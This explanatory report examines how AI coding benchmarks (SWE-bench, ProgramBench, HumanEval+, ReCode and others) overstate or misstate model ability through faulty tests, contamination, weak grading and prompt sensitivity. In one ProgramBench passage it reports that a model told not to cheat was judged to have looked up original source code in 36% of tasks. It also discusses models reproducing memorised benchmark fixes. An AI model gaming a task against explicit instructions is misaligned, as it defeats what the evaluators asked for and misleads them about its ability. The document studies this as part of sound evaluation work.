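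The best file score, 76.7%, is higher than the best function score, but that doesn't mean files are easier to write. An agent achieved the file score, and no agent attempted the function tasks. File prompts also included an outline of the file and a description of each missing function. Only files with at least three nontrivial functions were included, and each file counts once however many functions it has.

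A fairer comparison uses the 1,891 functions that appear in both sets of tasks. The researchers took each function out of the model's finished file and tested it in the original project, so mistakes elsewhere in the file didn't count. GPT-5.4 got 50.1% of these functions right when it wrote them one at a time and 55.0% when it wrote them as part of a file. Sonnet 4.6 got 40.2% and 51.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the related implementations in the file. But the task had removed the bodies of the file's main functions, so much of the improvement probably came from the outline, the descriptions and the model's own code for the other functions.

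In the whole-project tasks, agents started from a description, either alone or with a skeleton that contained the folders, files and interfaces but no working code. The table compares the best methods for files and for projects.

| Correct | Files, Codex | Projects from a description, Claude Code | Projects with a skeleton, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 66.0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Go | 82.9% | 16.7% | 58.3% |
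| Java | 82.8% | 36.4% | 18.2% |
| JavaScript | 88.5% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| Python | 61.5% | 7.7% | 30.8% |
| All | 76.7% | 22.4% | 31.0% |

Each language has only 11 to 13 projects, so one project shifts that language's score by eight or nine points. Even the overall rise from 22.4% to 31.0% is a difference of five projects.

The skeleton specified which parts the project needed, but the code also had to match a structure that someone else had designed. The share of projects that built fell from 74.1% to 62.1% with the skeleton. In Java, nine of the 11 projects built when Claude Code chose its own structure, and three built when it had to follow the skeleton.

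A model can score 31.0% even when most of its code is right, because a single failed test makes a whole project count as a failure. The projects that built passed 92.2% of their tests on average. The benchmark has about 40 function tasks per project. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each function right, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 40 right only 30% of the time.

All of this code is public, so contamination may have raised the scores. But GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 are no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones would probably do better.

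### SWE-bench: repairing existing projects

Most work on existing code involves changing it, but PolyCodeEval only tests filling in missing pieces. SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests changes with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project as it was before a change, along with the text of an *issue*, which is a user's bug report or feature request. It must find and edit the relevant code.

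OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark grades solutions with two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows whether the change has broken something else. HumanEval can't test for that because its problems include no other code that a change could break.

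In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each. They selected 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested, which became SWE-bench Verified. Scores have risen quickly since then. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* table, last updated on 1 September 2026, lists results for models that used mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program whose only tool is the command line.

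| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 88% | 76% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.6% | 46% | 28% | 14% |

The benchmark uses these times as its difficulty classes, and 91% of its tasks fall in the two classes below an hour. GPT-OSS-120B solved about 70% of the contest problems in Multi-LCB in both Python and Rust, but only a third of these repairs. The strongest models of 2026 solve nearly all of the repairs, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark because it is saturated.

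SWE-bench Multilingual applies the same method to other languages. Its 300 tasks come from 42 projects. The SWE-bench website lists 42 to 44 tasks each for Go, Java, PHP, Ruby, Rust and a combined JavaScript and TypeScript group, plus 30 for C and 12 for C++. Wizwand's *Coding on SWE-bench Multilingual*, a collection of published scores, has results for seven models from February 2026, which can be compared with Vals AI's figures for Python.

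| Model | Verified (Python) | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 72.0% |
| GLM-5 | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.4% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.6% | 70.2% |

The averages are almost equal, at 72.4% and 71.1%, and only Gemini 3 Pro has a gap clearly larger than chance would explain. The models ran in different agent programs and solved different tasks, so there could still be a moderate gap. But there is no sign of the collapse that Multi-LCB found in the Nemotron models, which failed almost every problem in Rust.

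### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench covers much more of a programmer's work than HumanEval does, but its scores can still mislead. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create, because of faulty tests and contamination.

To look for faults, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks:

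- In 35.5%, the tests insist on a detail that the issue doesn't mention. One issue asks Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives its function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for extra features. One task describes a single bug in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but the original change fixed three, and the tests cover all three.
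- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

Tests are more likely to be faulty in larger projects. HumanEval's prompt specifies the function's name and inputs, and the tests rely on nothing else. In a larger project, an issue report leaves the design to the programmer, but the tests were written for one particular design and can reject a correct solution that uses another.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and found that each could reproduce at least some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. Given one task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the exact change to the code. Another task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. While working on that task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added the parameter around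 version 4.1.

Faulty tests can therefore reward contamination. A model that has memorized the original fix will use the name `get_annotation`, which a model working from the issue alone is unlikely to guess.

The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. If nobody could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0%, so it failed 15 tasks and must have solved at least 67 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered the fixes or inferred the missing details from the project's conventions, or the audit may have been too strict. We can't tell which from the score alone. In terms of the overstatement formula, SWE-bench has a better mix of tasks, but the success rate on each kind of task may still be too high.

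OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a later and harder benchmark from Scale AI, after finding less contamination in it and no model that reproduced a complete fix word for word. But the scores vary with who runs the test. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a plain command-line agent and 54.7% with Codex, while the reported score was 57.7%. The small GPT-5.4 nano rose from 37.4% to 52.1% with the same change of agent.

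By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.0%, according to Anthropic documentation cited by R&D World (2026). In September, the software vendor Morph listed a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the best result on Scale's own standardised list was 61.5%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The two lists cover different models and set-ups, so the 28-point difference doesn't show whether developers exaggerate their scores.

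Newly written tasks avoid some of these problems. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks in five languages. People wrote its problems and tests instead of taking them from past issues. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, compared with 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%, compared with 88.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 5%, compared with 75.0%. The new tasks also need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro, so difficulty and contamination could both have contributed to the lower scores on DeepSWE.

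### ProgramBench: no code to start from

A model that repairs a project works within somebody else's design. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models can create a program without any starting code. The agent receives a finished program, which it can run but not read, along with its documentation, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. It can use any programming language and structure but has no internet access.

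The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. Half of them have more than 8,635 lines of code. An agent wrote a median of 770 tests per program by running each original program on many inputs and recording the results. The tests check only what the program does, so the name of an internal function can't cause a failure as it did with `get_annotation`. The model can also run the original program to see the expected result of any command.

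None of the nine models tested in May 2026 passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced the first complete solution, by GPT-5.5. It solved the program at two reasoning-effort settings, in C at one and in Python at the other.

Each agent had six hours and 1,000 steps, but the models submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of the runs, so lack of time wasn't the main obstacle. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands and wrote almost all of its code in one step, at an average cost of 33 cents per program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically used 868 commands and cost an average of $27 per program. GPT-5.4's low score may therefore be partly due to how soon it stopped, and a different agent program might have made it continue.

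Yang, Lieret and colleagues describe ProgramBench as a test of software design, but the score measures only behaviour, so a program written in one file can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. Among the solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests, the median solution had three files, compared with 15 in the original program, and most had less code than the original.

Contamination remains possible because the original programs are open source. To check for memorised code, the researchers told the models to use a different programming language from the original. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell, but those of the three GPT models rose by 4.2% each. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of models judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 36% of the tasks, mostly by looking up the source code.

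The scores from May are too old to show what the leading models can do now, and testing newer models can be difficult. When independent testers tried Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards redirected some prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened with every ProgramBench task, so a score reported for Fable 5 would have measured Opus 4.8.

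## Whether the tests catch wrong code

The gaps described so far all concern which tasks a benchmark contains. A benchmark can also set the right task and still accept a wrong answer. *Test adequacy* is the extent to which a problem's tests reject wrong solutions. It differs from coverage, because a thousand extra tests for a list exercise would make the grading stricter without adding web pages or databases to the benchmark. In 2023, adding hundreds of tests per HumanEval problem lowered GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 76.2%. Strong open models from 2025 lose only about five points on the same tests.

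### A wrong answer that passes

HumanEval's problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found that ChatGPT's answer passed all the original tests although it was wrong. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
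    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the body already produces the right answer. The second turns it back into a set, and Python sets don't keep their elements in order.

The function returns the correct lists for three of the original tests, `[]`, `[2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, but only by luck. Python orders whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 come out sorted. If both inputs are `[6, 8, 1]`, the function returns `[8, 1, 6]`, because 8 has a remainder of 0 and comes first.

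Code coverage gives no warning of this mistake. The function has no branches, so any single test runs all of its code.

### How EvalPlus writes new tests

Liu and colleagues built a program called EvalPlus to find such inputs automatically, and used it to turn HumanEval into a stricter version, HumanEval+. It works in five steps:

1. **Seed inputs.** ChatGPT receives the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and a request for more difficult ones. Three such prompts yield about 30 inputs per problem.
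2. **Mutation.** The program picks an input at random and makes a small change that suits its data type. It adds 1 to a number, repeats part of a string, or removes an item from a list. `[6, 8, 1]` could become `[6, 9, 1]` or `[6, 8, 8, 1]`. Each new input can itself be changed again, and the process aims for 1,000 more inputs per problem.
3. **Input conditions.** For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers wrote conditions such as `assert n > 0`. The program throws out inputs that violate them, since a description that covers only positive numbers doesn't settle what should happen with −3.
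4. **Comparison.** The program runs the model's function and a corrected reference solution on every input. Any difference in the results counts as a failure.
5. **Reduction.** As an option, the program selects a much smaller set of tests that should reject nearly the same wrong answers.

HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per problem. The researchers counted an average of 9.6 in the original HumanEval, or 7.3 excluding four problems that each run about a hundred random checks.

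When it reduces the test set, the program can require the smaller set to still run every branch of the reference solution. It can also require the set to still detect deliberate bugs, such as a `<` changed to `<=`, or reject other models' wrong answers. The table shows how GPT-4 scored with each selection.

| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
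| Selected by code coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Selected by deliberate bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Selected by other models' wrong answers | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Selected by all three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Sixteen well-chosen tests catch almost as much wrong code as 764. Of the three ways to choose them, code coverage works worst. Choosing tests that catch other models' wrong answers works best, probably because models tend to make the same mistakes, but a future model that makes unusual mistakes could pass those tests with wrong code.

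### Scores and rankings in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and almost all scored lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval. The table shows results for a single answer per problem.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% |
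| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% |

About one in seven of the GPT-4 answers that had passed HumanEval failed the stricter tests.

The extra tests clearly changed the scores, but there is little sign here that they changed which model was best. The researchers report that WizardCoder and Phind overtook ChatGPT on HumanEval+, but WizardCoder's lead is only two problems. The paper also gives averages over many randomly sampled answers, which are less noisy, and by that measure the three models rank in the same order on both versions of the benchmark. Phind leads ChatGPT by 71.6% to 69.4% on HumanEval and by 67.0% to 62.5% on HumanEval+, and WizardCoder is last on both.

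### Wrong reference solutions

Step 4 works only if the reference solution is right, and some of OpenAI's weren't. Problem 124 asks whether a date is valid, and its reference solution contains this check:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the code rejects every date with a day above 30, whatever the month, including valid dates such as 31 December 1999.

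The error did little harm in the original tests, because people wrote the expected answers by hand and no test exposed it. It would have done a lot of harm in EvalPlus, which uses the reference solution to generate the expected answers, because a correct function would have failed on 31 December. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote all the reference solutions. Comparing the old and new versions, they found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

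HumanEval+, the stricter version, also needed fixes. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists later corrections to the tests, prompts, input conditions or reference solutions of about 20 problems, so the 2023 scores may be slightly off.

### MBPP+ and its broken problems

MBPP had more basic faults, including prompts that made no sense. According to the release notes, the EvalPlus team built MBPP+ from Google's hand-checked subset of about 427 problems by dropping 28, correcting faulty solutions among the remaining 399, and raising the average number of tests per problem from 3.1 to 108.5.

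In April 2024, EvalPlus removed a further 21 broken problems, leaving 378, and told users to expect pass@1 to rise by about four points. Scores would rise by roughly that much if models had been failing all 21. For example, a model that had solved 279 of the previous 399 problems, or 70%, would now score 74%.

Broken problems lower a score and weak tests raise it, so an original MBPP score contains errors in both directions.

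### HumanEvalNext

EvalPlus left most of HumanEval's descriptions unchanged. Problem 47, for example, gives the median of `[-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20]` as 15, but the two middle values are 6 and 10, so the median is 8. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues revised all 164 problems by hand to create HumanEvalNext, which they present in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (2025). The revision took more than 100 hours, and an independent review took another 16.

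The researchers corrected the descriptions and reference solutions and added data types to every signature. If a description limits the permitted inputs, the reference solution now enforces the limit. The average number of tests per problem rose only from 8 to 16, but they chose the tests to include cases such as negative numbers and empty inputs. The number of problems with fewer than five tests fell from 34 to two. They also made some problems harder on purpose.

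Ten open models, all small and old by 2026 standards, scored an average of 31.2 points lower on HumanEvalNext than on HumanEval. The average drop is 26.2 points without CodeQwen1.5, which scored 87.2% on HumanEval, 45.7% on HumanEval+ and 11.0% on HumanEvalNext. No other model lost more than 17.4 points between HumanEval and HumanEval+, so CodeQwen1.5's scores look more like a mismatch between test runs than a real weakness in its code.

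Even that figure doesn't measure how many wrong answers HumanEval had accepted, because the problems changed. Koohestani and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3-mini revise the problems. Two reviewers slightly preferred its versions on average. Yet DeepSeek-Coder, the best model on both sets, scored 58.5% on the handmade revision and 35.4% on o3-mini's. How someone revises the problems can evidently affect the score as much as weaknesses in the original tests do.

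### Recent scores

The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) lists scores for several large open models on the original and the EvalPlus versions.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 98.8% | 93.3% | 95.5% | 81.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 98.2% | 92.7% | 97.4% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 97.6% | 92.7% | 94.2% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.9% | 88.4% | 93.4% | 77.2% |

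On HumanEval, the extra tests now lower these models' scores by about five points, compared with 12 for GPT-4 in 2023. HumanEval+ is itself close to saturation. On MBPP, the gap is still 14 to 16 points. The models may be writing a lot of subtly wrong code, or the stricter tests may check for behavior that the task descriptions don't specify.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Of these 1,080 solutions, 110 passed the tests shown to the model but failed the hidden ones. Two AI raters then judged whether the task description determined the answer that the hidden tests required, and for 68 of the 110 they agreed that it didn't. For instance, the MBPP task about a number and its reverse doesn't define the reverse of −12.

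On this reading, only about 4% of the solutions were clearly wrong, not 10%. But the judgments are rough. Dong made this comparison after seeing the results, and one of the raters was the AI agent that ran the experiments.

Extra tests can also reject correct code for other reasons. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added generated tests to 257 programming problems. The new tests let fewer wrong solutions through on 120 problems, but on 134 they rejected some solutions that had been passing as correct, in some cases because the new inputs took too long to process or fell outside the task description.

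Even 764 tests do not catch all wrong code. Dong examined 20 solutions that passed every test but that an AI reviewer objected to. Two of them gave a different answer from the reference solution on an input taken from the reviewer's objection.

### Better tests for the same problems

HumanEval+ and HumanEvalNext still consist of 164 short Python functions, and MBPP+ has fewer problems than MBPP, so these benchmarks correct the scores without testing a wider range of tasks.

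In the earlier example of overstatement, the benchmark score was 95%, but the user succeeded on only 67.5% of all tasks because most tasks involved libraries or surrounding code. Suppose the benchmark's tests also passed wrong code on 6% of its problems, so that the true success rate on self-contained functions is 89%. The user then succeeds on 65.7% of all tasks, and the score is 29.3 points too high. Perfect tests would lower the score to 89%, which is still 23.3 points too high.

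(Wider benchmarks don't automatically have better tests, as the faults in SWE-bench Verified show.)

### Correct but slow

Functional tests check speed only through a time limit, which is usually generous. In one EvalPlus release, the default limit per test was 0.2 seconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever was longer. A function that takes 0.1 seconds passes even if the reference solution is a thousand times faster.

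HumanEval's tests can miss large differences in speed. The first problem asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. If a list has 100,000 numbers and no two are that close, the nested loops in OpenAI's reference solution make about ten billion comparisons, whereas sorting the list first takes roughly two million. The tests use only short lists, on which both methods finish almost instantly.

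The EvalPlus team later added a speed test, EvalPerf, which uses 118 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with inputs chosen to strain slow programs. The model writes 100 solutions to each task. If at least ten are correct, EvalPerf measures up to 20 of them by counting the instructions the processor executes. It then ranks each one against reference solutions grouped by speed. If ten reference solutions fall into groups of 3, 2, 3 and 2, from slowest to fastest, a new solution that matches the third group scores 80%, because eight of the ten are no faster.

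Counting instructions avoids much of the random variation in running times, which can be larger than the differences between short programs.

### Correct but unsafe

Code can also pass every test and be dangerous to use. Suppose the task is to calculate the value of an expression that a user types:

```python
def calculate(expression):
    return eval(expression)
```

The function returns 14 for `"2 + 3 * 4"`, so it passes an ordinary test. But `eval` runs any Python code it receives, so if a website used this function, a visitor could type a command that reads or deletes files. The reference solution to HumanEval problem 160 also builds an expression from its inputs and passes it to `eval`.

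Jiang and colleagues tried to include security in the score. They gave three agent profiles, one based on GPT-4o and two on Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight attempts at each of ten tasks. Five tasks were ordinary algorithms and five invited unsafe shortcuts, such as running a shell command. A scanner searched the 240 programs for seven risky patterns, including `eval`. The researchers calculated each profile's pass@5 score twice, first counting every program that passed its tests and then only those that also passed the scanner. The scores were 100%, 98.8% and 79.3% both times.

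This result is poor evidence that the code was safe, because the scanner's threshold was too lenient. Each risky pattern lowered a program's security score by one-seventh, and a program needed 0.80 to pass, so a program with one `eval` scored 0.86 and passed. The pass@5 formula also hides problems. The scanner could have rejected four of the eight programs for every task without lowering a perfect score, because any five of the eight would still include at least one acceptable program.

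Jiang and colleagues also cite a much higher estimate from the security company Veracode. They say Veracode found serious flaws in about 45% of AI-written solutions that passed all their functional tests. Such a figure depends heavily on the tasks, since a function that sorts a list gives an attacker little to exploit.

A more direct method is to test for the flaw itself, for example by passing `calculate` an expression that tries to open a file and checking that the function rejects it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, lists Last Secure Code, a benchmark from the same year that combines hidden functional and security tests on 450 newly written tasks in seven languages.

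## Whether the answer survives a reworded prompt

*Prompt robustness* is the extent to which a model's answers stay correct when someone describes the same task differently. HumanEval and MBPP don't measure it because each problem has only one prompt, and stricter tests such as HumanEval+ change only the grading. Researchers can measure it by changing the descriptions and keeping the tests. Models from 2022 often failed after a typo, a renamed function or an extra blank line. In a 2026 test, paraphrasing the requirements did not lower GPT-5.2's score, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still lost more than ten points when a description left out details they could have asked about.

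### Four ways to change a prompt

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies more than 30 kinds of change, or *perturbations*, to HumanEval and MBPP. These are meant to be changes that could occur in practice and that leave the task the same.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Docstring | "at least 4 characters" becomes "ar leasy 4 characters" |
| Function name | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` |
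| Code syntax | a `for` loop becomes an equivalent `while` loop |
| Code format | an empty line appears after the existing code |

Changes to syntax and format can only be applied to existing code, so the prompts for these tests also included the first half of the reference solution, and the model had to write the rest.

ReCode's main score, *Robust Pass*, measures the worst case. The researchers create s perturbed versions of each prompt, and a problem counts as solved only if the model answers every version correctly. *Robust Drop* is the loss relative to the ordinary score:

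Robust Drop = (pass@1 − Robust Pass) / pass@1.

Suppose a model attempts ten problems with the original prompts and with three reworded versions.

| Prompts | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 80% |
| Version A | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 70% |
| Version B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 70% |
| Version C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 80% |
| All three versions | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 50% |

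Robust Pass is 50%, and Robust Drop is (80 − 50)/80, or 37.5%. No single version lowers the score by more than ten points, but each one makes the model fail a different problem. The model's answer to problem 9 changes from wrong to right. Another ReCode measure, *Robust Relative*, counts changes in both directions, so it is four problems out of ten, or 40%.

### Results from 2022

The researchers tested nine models with five versions of each change. The strongest was a 16-billion-parameter version of CodeGen trained mainly for Python.

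| What changes | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, Robust Pass | MBPP, original | MBPP, Robust Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Code syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Code format | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

Syntax changes caused the largest Robust Drop, averaging 73% on HumanEval and 93% on MBPP across all nine models. Docstring changes came next, at 61% and 75%.

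The average drop was larger on MBPP than on HumanEval for all four kinds of change. Wang and colleagues attribute this to MBPP's more varied coding style, which includes code indented by a single space. But weak models strongly affect the averages, and some of them solved only 13% of MBPP before any changes. CodeGen-16B's relative losses from docstring and function-name changes were almost the same on both benchmarks. On MBPP, it lost less from format changes and much more from syntax changes.

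Some of the failures followed small changes that left the task the same. One MBPP prompt contains a garbled request to check whether all the numbers in a list "are different from each other are not". InCoder, another of the models, solved the problem with that wording. After a program translated the sentence into German and back, the wording was clearer ("differ from each other"), but InCoder returned the opposite answer, with `!=` in place of `==`. CodeGen-16B correctly removed the lowercase letters from a string when the function was named `remove_lowercase`, but converted the whole string to lowercase when the name was `removeLowercase`.

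### Is the worst case a fair score?

Someone who sends one prompt needs to know how often a typical prompt works. In the ten-problem example, the average over the three reworded versions is 73%, which is a better estimate for that person than the Robust Pass of 50%. The worst case matters more to a company that wants a routine request to work however its customers phrase it.

ReCode's worst case is also very strict. Three of its ten docstring changes always produce the same text, but the other seven vary, so five rounds can produce 38 different descriptions of a problem. CodeGen-16B had to get all of them right. A model with an independent 98% chance on each would succeed on all 38 only 46% of the time. The drop grows with the number of versions, s, so Robust Pass scores based on different values of s aren't comparable.

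Randomness can lower a worst-case score even if nobody changes the prompt. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time would solve it five times in a row only 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their main experiment by always taking the model's most probable next word. *CREME* (2025), which tries to make code models more robust by editing their parameters, warns that small changes in pass rates may be random. If a model's answers vary between runs, a fair test would need a control group in which the same prompt is repeated unchanged.

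Worst-case scoring also magnifies faults in the perturbations. Five programmers checked a sample, and most of them judged the meaning fully preserved in 90% of cases. The rest may have changed the task slightly, and one bad version out of 38 is enough to fail a problem. For example, a synonym program replaced "string" with "chain", which is a synonym in everyday English but not in programming.

### Newer models

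Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran perturbed HumanEval prompts on two open models.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 37.2% |
| Extra quotation marks, spaces or lines around it | 36.8% | 30.7% |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional appeal | 40.2% | 17.8% |
| Typos, split words and similar damage | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The near-total collapse in the last row is weak evidence about the models' understanding. The models copied the damage into their code, as in `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which isn't valid Python. ReCode left function and variable names unchanged when it altered docstrings, to avoid unnatural prompts. A HumanEval prompt is partly code, so a program that splits words anywhere in it can also break the function signature. If the grader ran the broken signature together with the answer, no answer could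 have passed.

The original scores are also suspiciously low, since Arimbur measured more than 80% for both models on the same benchmark. Something in the set-up, perhaps the prompt format or the way the grader extracted the code, was evidently causing failures before anyone changed the prompts.

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 only on multiple-choice questions, with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's average score by at most 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. Typos lowered Claude's by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The leading models of late 2025 were therefore still sensitive to wording, but these figures may not carry over to code.

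*Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) includes a small test that does involve writing code. GPT-5.2 attempted 38 application-building tasks three times with each of three descriptions. Its average functional score was 0.42 with the original requirements and 0.49 with a paraphrase. These experiments suggest that a strong model can cope with ordinary paraphrases. They can't show how far the drops measured in 2022 have shrunk, because an average can hide tasks that flip from right to wrong and none of the experiments combines ReCode's perturbations with its worst-case scoring.

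### Prompts in other natural languages

Translating a prompt into Japanese or Hindi rewords the description without changing the task. mHumanEval, which Brahman and Mahoor list among related benchmarks, extends HumanEval to prompts in 204 natural languages. *HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) combines 23 natural languages with 12 programming languages. It has 80 prompts for each combination, 22,080 in total, so researchers can check whether a model has trouble with the language of the request or the language of the code. HumanEval-style prompts may make the test too easy for the model, though. If they keep the English function name and the examples, a model can often guess the task without understanding the description.

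In *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, the same problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. The problems came from BigCodeBench and two contest sites, AtCoder and LeetCode. The gap between the best and worst language was 3.6 to 6.6 points for open models and 2.7 to 15.6 points for closed ones, depending on the benchmark.

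Models often scored best on prompts in the languages in which the site or benchmark officially publishes its problems. They may have seen the official texts in training, or the translations may have lost details. Translating prompts into English did not always help. On AtCoder, whose problems are long and often told as stories, it raised the open models' median score by 3.2% but lowered the closed models' by 5.3%.

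### Vague and incomplete prompts

A rewording leaves the task the same if exactly the same programs are correct answers to both prompts. Most typos meet this condition. Deleting a necessary detail changes the task because more programs become correct, and adding a contradiction changes it because no program can be correct.

In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite HumanEval and MBPP descriptions into all three kinds of unclear prompt. Five researchers reviewed the rewritten descriptions. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval.

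| Description | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 86.0% |
| Incomplete | 45.1% | 61.1% |
| Ambiguous | 34.8% | 56.1% |
| Contradictory | 6.7% | 8.5% |

Larbi and colleagues describe these drops as a lack of robustness, but they graded the answers with the original tests, which accept only the original meaning. A program that follows a different reasonable reading fails, and nobody could reliably satisfy a contradictory prompt. The models also rarely detected the problem, which is stronger evidence of a weakness. When asked to sort descriptions into clear and unclear, the best model scored 0.47 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

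A good programmer would ask a question when a prompt is unclear. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) tests whether models do the same, using HumanEval problems edited by hand so that a question is the right response. Some of the edits were too slight to call for a question, so *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) revised the benchmark. *ClarEval* (2026) applies the idea on a larger scale, with 2,250 ambiguous tasks made from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench.

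In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems. The model could write its program immediately or ask questions first, one at a time. If a question matched a missing detail, the model received the answer.

| Model | Full description | Details missing, questions allowed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 41.1% | 0.70 |
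| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 39.1% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 27.7% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 29.8% | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 27.2% | 1.26 |

The tasks required an average of 1.65 questions. Most models asked too few, and Gemini asked more than necessary but often about the wrong things. Reasoning didn't help Claude. With reasoning, it asked even fewer questions and scored 34.3%. Several models reliably asked about the number of decimal places, but none asked about tie-breaking rules in more than one case out of eight.

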